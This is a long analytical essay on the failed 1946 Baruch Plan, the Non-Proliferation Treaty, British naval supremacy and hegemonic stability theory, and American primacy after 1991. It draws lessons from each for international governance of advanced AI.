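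American leaders were not very committed either. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch and his advisers thought they had made the best offer the United States could make. They preferred failure to further concessions because they expected to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, by contrast, seems to have been a sincere proposal for international control.

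Secrecy helped sustain American confidence in the nuclear monopoly. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he could dismiss critics by saying they hadn't seen the evidence. Bush, the chemist James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard expected a much earlier Soviet bomb, but security rules kept them from arguing the case openly. If Truman had known in 1946 that the monopoly would last only three more years, he would have had a stronger reason to bargain with it before it lost its value.

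In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. In February 1946, a month before the consultants finished their work, reports of Soviet atomic spies turned opinion further against sharing.

At the time, the American and Soviet governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, which made each more suspicious of the other's promises. The United States saw Soviet power advancing in several places and became less willing to surrender the bomb, its one clear military advantage. Soviet officials doubted that a United Nations atomic authority would be neutral, because the organization was full of American allies. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the authority to be American in practice.

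### Could other terms have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan failed for so many reasons that removing any one of them would not have saved it. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the outcome. Success would have needed a very different world. For example, Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or the United States and the Soviet Union might have had equal conventional and atomic forces, making a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Leaders might also have cared far more about an arms race decades away.

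Oppenheimer was more critical of his own government. In a January 1948 passage that Summerscales quotes, he called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation but asked why the United States had failed at something so important to it. He thought Washington should have dealt directly with the Soviet leadership instead of relying on a United Nations forum with little power. Summerscales adds that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but rejected Baruch's version at once.

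That contrast is not enough to show that the original plan would have succeeded. Like Baruch's version, it would have put foreign staff in charge of Soviet mines and let the United States keep its bombs until near the end of the process. Removing the veto clause would have pleased Moscow and required little of Washington, but would have left both problems in place. A better test of Stalin would have been an offer to stop making bombs as soon as the authority began work, but Washington never made one. Such an offer would have been hard to make because Stalin might have accepted it and secretly continued his own programme.

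Calling the failure "overdetermined" is still a slight overstatement, because the causes were connected. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves say that the structural obstacles fed the confusion and the lack of political support. If mutual fear lay behind Stalin's secrecy, Baruch's hard terms and the fading of American interest, there may be closer to two separate explanations than five. There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that better drafting alone would not have persuaded Stalin to open his country and stop his bomb programme.

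### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better

Even if the Baruch Plan had been fully carried out, it would have left the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. Nobody would have had atomic bombs, but only the Americans and their wartime partners would have known from experience how to build them, so the United States would have had a head start if the system had broken down ten years later. The Acheson-Lilienthal board intended something like this. It required that, if the plan failed, a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure compared with any other.

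In the transition section of Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board admitted that the plan would hasten the end of the American monopoly and eventually remove nearly all the advantages that went with it. Many Americans saw this as a generous sacrifice, but Soviet leaders saw a scheme that would stop their programme before it had produced anything. Stalin expected to catch up, and a rival who expects that has little reason to accept such a bargain.

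The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 looks even more unequal than the Baruch Plan. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, and forbids every other member to acquire the bomb. Yet almost every country has joined. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by then, and it wanted to keep the weapon from West Germany as much as the United States wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers. The non-nuclear states received access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament, and the right to withdraw at three months' notice. Many were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join and built their own weapons.

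The treaty also depends on inspection, the method that the 1946 board had declared hopeless. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects national nuclear programmes but does not own them. Its record is better than the board would have predicted, though North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Satellites, seismic stations and air sampling have helped by letting outsiders detect some activities without entering the country. But the treaty required far less of the superpowers than Baruch's plan would have, and between them they had built tens of thousands of weapons by the 1980s.

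### A Baruch Plan for AI

Some campaigners now want a similar plan for AI. Rufo Guerreschi is president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of ten non-governmental organisations with more than forty advisers. Guerreschi says it is trying to reach about a dozen people who could persuade President Trump to co-lead a treaty on superintelligence with China. The online post *you need to know about the baruch plan* also draws the parallel with superintelligence, but calls the American side of the 1946 bargain a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually.

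*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that nuclear models raise expectations too high and distract from practical rules for particular sectors. Several papers in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* also describe traditional arms control as a poor fit for AI as capable as people across most tasks, and propose new kinds of governance.

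Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the more hostile claim that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat, an argument that also appears in a July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else would help it catch up.

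The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, yet it refused the American plan, so being behind does not by itself make a country want controls. The Soviet position depended on the terms. The Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet program before the United States disarmed, whereas Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the United States first. Dodge and Hochberg in effect warn against an AI agreement that, like Gromyko's, would restrain the leader first. Their claim about Chinese intentions is an assertion about a treaty that doesn't exist, but any serious proposal would need to leave the United States tolerably safe if China cheated, and China tolerably safe if the United States did.

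An agreement to control AI should in some ways be easier to reach than one on the bomb was in 1946. China already has advanced AI, so it and the United States are closer to the parity that Zaidi and Dafoe thought would have helped. Both countries could also stop training their largest models on the same day, and either could start again if the other broke the agreement, because both would still have their chips. Inspection might be harder to reverse than a pause in training. If inspectors copied a model while checking a data centre, its owner could not make it secret again, just as Stalin could not have made the locations of his mines secret again once inspectors had mapped them.

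Ownership of AI would also be harder. An authority with the powers proposed in 1946 would have to take over the most valuable work of some of the world's largest companies, and it would need enough of their best researchers to stay ahead of anyone trying to evade it.

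## British naval supremacy and the theory that a dominant power keeps order

The Baruch Plan would have put the most dangerous technology of its day under an international authority. If no such authority can exist, a dominant state might keep order by itself, and nineteenth-century Britain is the usual example. Britain was the strongest naval power for most of the century after 1815, and it used its navy to suppress the Atlantic slave trade and to force open China's ports. In the 1970s, economists and political scientists generalized from its record, and from that of the United States after 1945, to a theory that international order depends on one leading power. The theory explains well why a large state will sometimes pay for things that benefit everyone, but it doesn't show that only a single large state can provide them.

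### How command of the sea became influence

Britain came out of the wars against Napoleon with by far the largest navy in the world. Its influence was strongest over things that moved by sea. Warships could not decide a war on land, and in 1864 Prussia and Austria took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark despite British warnings.

British yards built most of the world's steamships in the late nineteenth century, so the Admiralty could usually get more warships, and get them sooner, than any rival. London's banks lent to foreign governments, and its underwriters insured foreign ships. Steamships needed frequent supplies of coal, and Britain held a chain of ports that stocked it, including Gibraltar, Malta, Aden, Singapore and Hong Kong. In 1904, Russia sent its Baltic fleet to fight Japan, which was Britain's ally. Britain would not let the fleet coal at British ports, so the Russians had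 to take on fuel from German merchant ships along the way.

British companies owned most of the world's undersea telegraph cables. Within hours of declaring war on Germany in August 1914, Britain cut the German cables in the Channel. Germany then had to send many of its messages by radio or over other countries' lines, where the British could intercept them.

The navy had to stay ahead of more than one rival, because two of them might combine. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 adopted the two-power standard, under which Britain would keep at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies together, then those of France and Russia. Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the navy, hoped that a large programme would discourage both countries and so save money later. In *British and Foreign Navies*, an exchange in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he assured members that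 new French and Russian ships did not upset his calculations and that the fleet would equal any two others in fighting power by 1894.

The government asked for £21.5 million, including the cost of ten battleships. The resolution in Hansard spread £10 million of this over seven years and the rest over five, so that shipyards would not have to stop and wait for an annual vote. An opponent of the spending, quoted in Hansard in May 1889, reminded the House that Hamilton had told his constituents a year earlier that British superiority was greater than it had been for years and still growing.

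The programme did not deter other powers for long. France and Russia together soon began twelve battleships, against the ten that Britain had completed. Hansard records that in December 1893 Hamilton, by then in opposition, asked for "a considerable addition" to the navy at once. A further programme costing over £31 million followed in 1894. Britain could afford to keep its lead, but had to fund new shipbuilding every few years to do so.

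### The slave trade, Copenhagen and China

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, although British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. For the next sixty years the navy hunted slavers off West Africa, South America and the Caribbean, while British diplomats bribed and bullied other governments into giving up the trade. Kaufmann and Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign, mostly to disease, and that it cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

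Very little of that money went on policing. Patrols, courts and diplomacy came to 0.05 per cent of national income. The two largest items were lost business in the slave trade, including supplies to slave traders (0.55 per cent), and reduced exports to the British West Indies (0.54 per cent). Britain would have borne most of these losses by giving up the trade and freeing its own slaves, even if it had never stopped a foreign ship. The published items add up to 1.95 per cent, which differs from the published total by the figure for lost exports to West Africa, so the total may leave that item out.

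Britain's withdrawal did not stop the slave trade. Slavers switched to other flags and took an average of 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Brazil enforced its ban on slave imports only in 1850, after a short war with Britain, and Cuba only in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. The campaign also damaged Britain's relations with stronger countries. French anger at British searches of French merchant ships forced Britain to suspend a search agreement in 1845, and the quarrel helped push Britain towards Russia, a rival it distrusted more than France.

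Britain's dominant navy made its campaign against the slave trade possible but doesn't explain why Britain wanted it. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, which found that members voted to keep them mainly because they opposed slavery on principle. Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign to Protestant Dissenters who wanted to root out corruption in English society, and whose support the main political factions sometimes needed. A dominant state with different voters, or no voters, might have used the same ships to protect the slave trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* objects to treating the campaign as a heroic model and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

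Britain also accepted some limits on its power. In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, despite having long claimed wider rights, it agreed that neutral ships could carry an enemy's goods, except contraband, and that a blockade was lawful only if warships actually enforced it. In return, the other signatories gave up privateering, the licensing of private ships to raid enemy trade. This was valuable to Britain, which had the most merchant ships to lose. The limits did not survive the First World War, when Britain stretched the definition of contraband until it covered nearly everything Germany imported.

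Weaker states had less protection. In 1807 Britain feared that Napoleon would take over the fleet of neutral Denmark. It demanded the ships, bombarded Copenhagen when the Danes refused, and seized the fleet. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy from 1904, suggested doing the same to Germany's growing fleet, but Edward VII told him he must be mad. Some American generals later wanted similar preventive action against the Soviet bomb programme.

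In 1839 Chinese officials destroyed opium that British merchants had brought in illegally. Britain sent a fleet, and under the treaty of 1842 China gave up Hong Kong, paid an indemnity and opened five ports. A second war, which Britain fought alongside France from 1856 to 1860, opened more ports and led to the legalisation of opium. Britain was careful with France and the United States, which could hurt it, and generous where its voters cared. China had neither protection, and the wars are evidence that Britain, the strongest naval power, did poorly at restraining itself towards others.

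### From copying rivals to HMS Dreadnought

For much of the nineteenth century, Britain let others take the risk of inventing new kinds of warship. It had the largest fleet and therefore the most to lose from anything that made existing ships obsolete. In 1859 France launched the *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, which had a wooden hull covered with iron plates. Little more than a year later, Britain launched HMS *Warrior*, a larger and faster ship with an iron hull, and it soon had more ironclads than France. Waiting worked because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, and because British industry could produce more of whatever proved useful.

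In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four guns of that size. Its steam turbines also made it faster than any of them. The ship made older battleships second-rate, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. Fisher still had a good reason to build it. The United States and Japan were already planning ships armed mainly with heavy guns, so the new type was coming anyway, and Britain could at least have the first one.

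But the change also helped Germany. Its naval laws of 1898 and 1900 had committed it to a large battle fleet, and it now had to compete with a handful of new British ships instead of decades of accumulated ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, wanted a fleet large enough to deter Britain from fighting it, but did not think it had to equal the Royal Navy. He reasoned that even a victory might leave Britain too weak to face a third country.

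Britain responded by building faster. In 1909, during a public scare about German shipyards, it decided to build eight dreadnoughts instead of the planned four. In 1912 it dropped the two-power standard and aimed for 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany alone. It had also allied with Japan and settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia, which let it bring warships home from distant seas. Britain still had the larger fleet when war broke out in 1914, but it had kept its lead by relying on other powers and could no longer act alone.

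An AI developer could partly lose its lead in the same way. Existing models are worth little once a rival has a much better one, just as old battleships were against dreadnoughts. But data centres stay useful, because their owner can use the same chips to train the next model. Britain's shipyards gave it a similar advantage after 1906 and were a large part of why it stayed ahead.

### When one state will pay for everyone

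The theory began with *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States would not. He thought someone had to keep a market open for other countries' goods, continue lending abroad in bad times and supply cash in a panic. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) quotes his conclusion that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer."

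In 1976 the political scientist Stephen Krasner asked whether trade was freest when one state was far ahead. According to Middlebury's *Hegemonic stability theory*, he compared the openness of trade in different periods with the distribution of national income, income per head and military power. The hypothesis fitted the free trade of the mid-nineteenth century and the years after 1945, but not the period from 1900 to 1913 or the years between the wars. Krasner explained the mismatches by arguing that states keep old policies until a crisis forces a change. That may be true, but a theory that allows lags of several decades is hard to prove wrong.

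Robert Gilpin added a cycle of rise and decline to this theory in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A state wins a great war and builds an order that suits it. The cost of defending the order then grows faster than the state's income, rivals catch up, and eventually another great war decides who will lead. Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1945 fit the start of the cycle, but the handover between them is a poor match for its end because they fought the world wars on the same side.

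The theory that a dominant power keeps order rests on an argument about public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be kept from enjoying once they exist. Every trading country gains from a sea lane free of pirates, for example, whether or not it helped pay for it, so each would prefer that someone else do the work. Game Theory 101's *Hegemonic Provision of Public Goods* argues that a large state gains more from such a good than a small one does, and so finds the same cost easier to justify.

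Let B be the total benefit to all states, s the share that goes to one of them and C the cost. That state will pay for everything by itself when

sB > C, or s > C ÷ B

Suppose that clearing the seas of pirates is worth 100 to the world and costs 24. A state with 40 per cent of world trade gains 40 and pays 24, for a net gain of 16, so it sends its navy and other states benefit without paying. If trade is spread evenly over ten states, each gains only 10 and none will pay 24, although the world would be 76 better off. A hegemon therefore stops paying when its share of trade falls below 24 per cent, and on the simplest version of the theory, order then collapses.

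Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, showed that this last step doesn't follow. The simple version assumes that states can't act together. If they can, a group will find it worthwhile to supply the good when its members' combined share is large enough:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)B > C

Suppose the old hegemon has declined to 20 per cent and two rivals have risen to the same level. None of the three would pay 24 for a benefit of 20. But any two of them could pay 12 each, leaving each with a net benefit of 8. If each expects the other to stop when it does, neither gains by quitting, because it would lose a benefit of 20 to save 12. *Hegemonic stability theory* (2005), an online summary, describes this as free riders starting to contribute because they prefer a smaller net benefit to none.

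It is hard to decide which two states will contribute, because the third gets its 20 without contributing. All three may hold out, each hoping to be the third. Small groups have an advantage here because each member can see what the others are doing and knows that its own contribution matters.

Snidal went further and argued that a hegemon's decline can leave the world better off, with the costs more fairly shared. In the same invented example, suppose that better patrols would cost another 30 and bring another 60 in benefits. The hegemon, with its 40 per cent share, would gain only 24, so it would not pay for them. The three later powers would gain 12 each, so they could pay 10 each and still benefit. If one quit, the other two would gain only 24 between them, less than the cost, and would give up as well, so each has a reason to stay. The world's net benefit would rise from 76 to 106.

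Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's defence of his claim ill-founded, but reached much the same conclusion with a different model. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, offers a plausible real case, arguing that a group of great powers replaced the United States as hegemon in the mid-1970s, when the leaders of the richest democracies began to hold the annual summits that became the G7. But most G7 members were American allies under American military protection, which made trust easier than it would be between the United States and China.

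Free trade may not be a public good, because a country can exclude others from its market. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, sets out this criticism along with others, but thinks the critics overstate their case. If a leader can exclude others, it can also demand something in return for access, so the calculation above no longer describes its choice.

### The Depression and what came after American dominance

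The theory was developed to explain the 1930s, but the decade gives it mixed support. The United States produced about two-fifths of the world's manufactures in the late 1920s, so it had the size the theory requires of a dominant power. Yet it raised its tariffs in 1930 and cut its lending abroad. When a large Austrian bank failed in 1931, no country lent enough to stop the panic from spreading to Germany and then Britain, which left the gold standard that September.

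Kindleberger's answer is that a stabiliser has to be willing as well as able. But the theory was supposed to explain willingness. It still can if American leaders thought they gained little from a stable world economy, which is plausible for a country that sold most of its output at home. Otherwise, American politics has to explain the unwillingness, and the distribution of power between countries explains less. Prabhakar (2010) argues in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and the 20th Century International Economy* that the theory explains neither the failure between the wars nor the success after 1945.

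Cooperation among a small group of powers did not work well in the 1930s either. Roosevelt rejected a plan to stabilise currencies at the London conference of 1933, and the United States, Britain and France did not reach even a loose agreement to avoid competitive devaluations until 1936. Three large economies could cooperate without a hegemon, but they did so years after the worst of the damage.

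Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, asked what happens to rules once the state that made them declines. He accepted that American power had been important in setting up the post-war system, but argued that international regimes, the shared rules and procedures that states follow in a particular field, are "easier to maintain than to create." In his 1982 article, he explained that a working regime gives governments regular contact and reliable information about one another's plans, so they have reason to keep it even when they would no longer have the will to build it. This would account for the lags that Krasner had to add to his theory.

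The history since then supports Keohane up to a point. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and the system of fixed exchange rates broke down within two years. The International Monetary Fund survived by taking on other work, and governments went on cutting tariffs through the post-war trade agreement, which became the World Trade Organization in 1995. But this tests his claim only if American dominance had ended, and the United States remained the largest national economy throughout. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recalls that scholars argued over whether it had ended during the two decades when the theory led the field, before the theory faded into obscurity.

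The United States also kept the power to damage international institutions. It blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019 as a result. Institutions can outlast a leader's dominance, but they are much more vulnerable to a leader that turns against them while it is still strong.

### Order on the leader's terms

Snidal distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon pays and others benefit, from a coercive one, in which it makes others contribute. The sums above describe only the benevolent version. A coercive hegemon can provide order and still leave some countries worse off than they would be without a hegemon.

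Britain provided benefits to other countries and also imposed terms on weaker ones. It opened its own market to foreign grain in 1846 and kept sea lanes open to most countries' ships in peacetime. It also held China's import tariffs to about 5 per cent by treaty, while British India drew a large part of its revenue from opium. Chinese governments had no say in this arrangement, though British merchants could call it free trade. People who argue that a dominant state supplies order should therefore say who decides what counts as order and who bears the burden of it. It is also unclear whether Britain ran the system in the way the theory requires. Keohane noted in 1982 that researchers had begun to doubt that Britain was hegemonic in any meaningful sense.

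### An American hegemon in AI

Some people have applied this argument to AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States and its allies must keep a healthy lead and use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that denying China enough chips could leave the United States and its allies as the only ones with the best models, at least for a time, and that they might turn this into a lasting advantage. A state with a wide lead can also slow down to take precautions, whereas a state with a close rival may fear that any delay will let the rival overtake it.

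Critics reply that winning an AI race would not be enough to make the United States a hegemon, because it would also need allies who gain from the arrangement and institutions that other states accept as legitimate. If it alienated those allies while pursuing its lead, it might have little except military threats to enforce safety rules. Seeking dominance could also provoke the competition it was meant to end, as Britain's naval programme of 1889 did.

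The public-goods condition supports part of the case for American leadership. A leading state would have reason to fund AI safety research and publish the results whenever its own share of the benefit exceeded the cost. But it could not make a rival's systems safe by taking more care over its own. Britain faced the same problem when it abolished its slave trade in 1807 and other countries' ships carried on trading. It stopped the trade to Brazil by sending warships into Brazilian harbours, but the United States could not safely do the same to a nuclear-armed China.

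## What the United States did with its primacy after 1991

The dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left the United States with a wider lead than Victorian Britain ever had. Britain commanded the sea, but France and Russia had larger armies and spent more on their forces. The United States had no equal on land, at sea or in the air, and it had the largest economy. For the next two decades, no major power formed an alliance against it. Between January 1991 and March 2003, the United States went to war four times against weaker states. American primacy coincided with peace among the major powers, but it left the decision to use force largely to Washington.

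### The unipolar moment

In *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) measured the American lead when it was about at its widest. The United States was set to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next fifteen to twenty countries combined, using only 3.5 per cent of its GDP. It spent three times as much on military research as the next six powers together. Its economy was twice the size of Japan's, then the second largest. The economic gap had widened since the Cold War. Between 1990 and 1998, the American economy grew by 27 per cent, the European Union's by 15 per cent and Japan's by 9 per cent, according to the American journal VQR.

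The period's usual name comes from *The Unipolar Moment*, by the newspaper columnist Krauthammer (1990). He expected other powers to draw level with the United States in "perhaps another generation or so". He also thought the danger of war was growing, because small hostile states would soon have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them. He took Iraq as the model for such states. He wanted the United States and its allies to deny them technology, and to disarm by force those that refused outside control. He saw chaos as the only alternative to American dominance. The rapid spread of nuclear weapons he expected did not happen, and only Pakistan and North Korea have carried out a first nuclear test since he wrote.

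In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity would be both durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no rival could hope to win a contest for leadership, and that American alliances and troops gave the major powers of Europe and East Asia less reason to arm against their neighbours. He thought the main threat to this arrangement was that the United States would lose interest and withdraw.

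Brooks and Wohlforth argued that other states would not combine against the United States as they had against Napoleon, though many scholars expected them to. Oceans protect the United States and make it less threatening to others. China, Russia, Japan and Germany are close to one another, so any of them that armed heavily enough to worry Washington would alarm its neighbours first. Brooks and Wohlforth also argued that earlier coalitions had formed to stop a state from becoming dominant, and that there was no precedent for one bringing down a state that was already dominant. Most major powers had cut their defence budgets as a share of GDP since 1995, which suggests they were not preparing to resist the United States.

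### Weak states without a protector

In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro accepts that a world with one great power cannot have a war between great powers, but he is concerned with the other states. He classes those with nuclear weapons as major powers because they could deter an American attack, and the rest as minor powers, however rich they are.

During the Cold War, a minor power that quarrelled with one superpower could look to the other for protection. This made local disputes dangerous for the whole world, but it also gave each superpower a reason to leave the other's clients alone. After 1991, minor powers had no other superpower to turn to, so most went along with the United States. A few did not, typically because the United States was protecting a neighbour against which they had an old grievance, or because they found the existing arrangement intolerable.

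A state in that position can't know what the United States will want from it in five years. Its best protection is to arm, ideally with nuclear weapons. But a bomb would put it permanently beyond American coercion, so the United States demands that it stop. If the state gives in, it is certain to lose that protection, whereas if it refuses, it will probably, but not certainly, lose a war. Some governments refuse, which gives the United States a reason to attack before the weapon is ready. Bas and Coe's model of preventive war has the same logic, but in the late 1940s the prospect of fighting the Red Army was a strong reason not to attack. The prospect of fighting a country such as Iraq was a much weaker deterrent.

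War can also start more directly, when a minor power tries a small change and wrongly expects the United States to let it pass. Saddam Hussein made this mistake when he invaded Kuwait in August 1990. After Iraq's defeat, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

Monteiro thinks these paths are open even when the United States only wants to preserve the status quo. If it wants to change the status quo, for example by removing a hostile government, war becomes even more likely. Withdrawal would keep it out of such wars only if it left every region outside its own, and other countries would then be freer to fight each other. Nobody can test this last claim, because the United States has never tried such a withdrawal.

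Each war also gives the remaining hold-outs a reason to seek nuclear weapons faster. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country already had nuclear weapons. Iran expanded its nuclear programme, and Monteiro thought the United States would probably oppose this, by force if necessary. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's main nuclear sites.

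The theory fits Afghanistan much less well. Replying to Monteiro in *Article Review 17*, Wohlforth (2012) found it hard to connect the theory to the Taliban, al-Qaeda or the White House in 2001. The United States invaded because al-Qaeda had attacked it from Afghan soil, and a bipolar world would not obviously have prevented either the attack or the invasion.

### Thirteen years of war out of twenty-two

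Using the Correlates of War Project's list of wars between states, Monteiro calculates that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 per cent. Those years are 1991 (Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo) and 2001 to 2011 (Afghanistan). The Iraq war, which he dates from 2003 to 2010, adds no years because it overlaps with the war in Afghanistan. By the same method, great powers spent 18 per cent of their years at war in the multipolar period before 1946 and 16 per cent during the Cold War.

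Wohlforth called this a very convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". In both wars, the United States overthrew the government within weeks and then fought insurgents on behalf of its replacement. Those two long campaigns against insurgents account for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. If we count only the years in which American forces were fighting another government (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), the total falls to four out of 22, or 18 per cent, the same as in the multipolar period.

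The Cold War figure of 16 per cent also looks too low. It is based on 14 war years for the two superpowers together. Korea and Vietnam account for 13 of these on the usual dates, so the count must omit the Soviet war in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989, although the post-1991 count includes the American war there. Adding the Soviet war would raise the figure to about 28 per cent. The United States did fight often after 1991, but the claim that it fought several times as often as earlier great powers depends on treating two occupations as wars between states.

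Wohlforth prefers to measure the likelihood that any person will die in organised violence, and by that measure he considered the years after 1990 the most peaceful on record. Monteiro measures something different, and the strongest state can do much of the fighting even when there is little war overall.

### What held Washington back

In 1991 the United States fought Iraq with the Security Council's permission. The Council gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait. The American-led coalition attacked two days later and drove the Iraqi army out within six weeks. It then stopped, though it could have advanced on Baghdad. President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later explained that going further would have exceeded the United Nations mandate, split the coalition and left American troops occupying a hostile country. The first two reasons are evidence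 that the terms on which other countries had consented to the war limited it, while the third would have applied even without a coalition.

Krauthammer dismissed the coalition as "pseudo-multilateralism", a cover for an American decision. He thought presidents wanted the cover mainly because many American voters distrusted unilateral war. The Senate vote supports his view, since the war was approved by only 52 to 47 even with the Security Council's backing. But if voters insist on a coalition, its members gain some influence over the war's aims.

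Kosovo was a province of Yugoslavia where Serbian forces were attacking the Albanian majority. From March to June 1999, the United States and its NATO allies bombed Yugoslavia without seeking authorization from the UN Security Council, where Russia would have vetoed it. Russian opposition did not prevent the war, but it affected how the war ended. In May, Russia and the G7 agreed on a plan that included UN peacekeepers and a guarantee of Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, and Russia then pressed Serbia to accept it. The United States was willing to make a concession for Russia's help because it wanted to avoid a ground invasion.

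Nothing comparable restrained the United States over Iraq in 2003. In November 2002 the Security Council had warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if it failed to disarm, but France, Russia and China would not support a further resolution authorising an invasion. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. They overthrew Saddam in three weeks and found no nuclear, chemical or biological arsenal. American voters might have restrained their government, but the attacks of September 2001 had frightened them, and the Senate had approved the use of force by 77 to 23 without a United Nations mandate for an invasion. The insurgency restrained the United States afterwards. The toll of the occupation turned American opinion against it, and in 2008 the United States agreed with the new Iraqi government to withdraw its troops by the end of 2011.

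The United States also used its primacy to make others safer, most clearly in its dealings with the former Soviet republics. In late 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million helping them secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had inherited nuclear weapons and sent the warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. They received money and, in 1994, written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that their borders would be respected.

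This worked because Washington and Moscow wanted the same thing, and because the money was useful to governments that had almost none. The weak point was the assurances, which bound nobody to defend Ukraine and which Russia broke by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full invasion in 2022. If an AI leader asks a government to give up a dangerous programme in return for promises, that government will know this history.

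### Can a leader bind itself?

*After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist John Ikenberry, gives the best-known account of why weaker states would consent to American leadership. It argues that a state that has just won a great war can either use its power freely while that power lasts, which will frighten others into resisting, or accept rules and join institutions that give weaker states a say in what it does. The second course makes weaker states less afraid of domination or abandonment, so they go along with its leadership. The leader gives up some freedom now in exchange for an order that will still suit it when it is weaker. Ikenberry thought democracies find this easier because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby their governments.

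Monteiro objects that Ikenberry's argument attributes peace to the character of the United States rather than to unipolarity. The institutions Ikenberry had in mind date from the early Cold War, when the Soviet threat gave Washington a strong reason to keep its allies content.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a hard test for self-binding. If institutions had bound the United States, the failure to get a second Security Council resolution would have stopped the invasion, but the United States went ahead and no other member of the Council could prevent it. A weaker version of the claim holds up better: a leader can break the rules, but it loses some of the help it would otherwise receive. Other countries paid most of the bill for the 1991 war, while American taxpayers paid nearly all of the bill for the 2003 war. Even this loss of help was limited, since NATO survived and France and Germany went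 on working with the United States in Afghanistan.

The consequences of invading Iraq in 2003 came slowly for the United States, and the people who decided on the war had given them little weight. A promise by the leading AI state to submit to international rules would therefore be worth most where breaking it would have immediate consequences for that state.

### The argument over soft balancing

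Other governments resisted the United States over Iraq, but without arms or alliances. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, uses the term "soft balancing" for attempts to delay, frustrate and undermine a strong state's policies through international institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy. He warned that if the United States kept using force unilaterally, soft balancing could develop into traditional balancing, with alliances and arms build-ups. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, classed the reactions to both Kosovo and Iraq as soft balancing. He argued that second-rank powers did not arm against the United States because none of them feared for its existence.

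Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, replied that governments obstruct each other for many reasons, and that an act should count as soft balancing only if the government would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. France had left NATO's military command in the 1960s, and European allies had refused to help in Vietnam, both before unipolarity. They then examined each opponent of the Iraq war.

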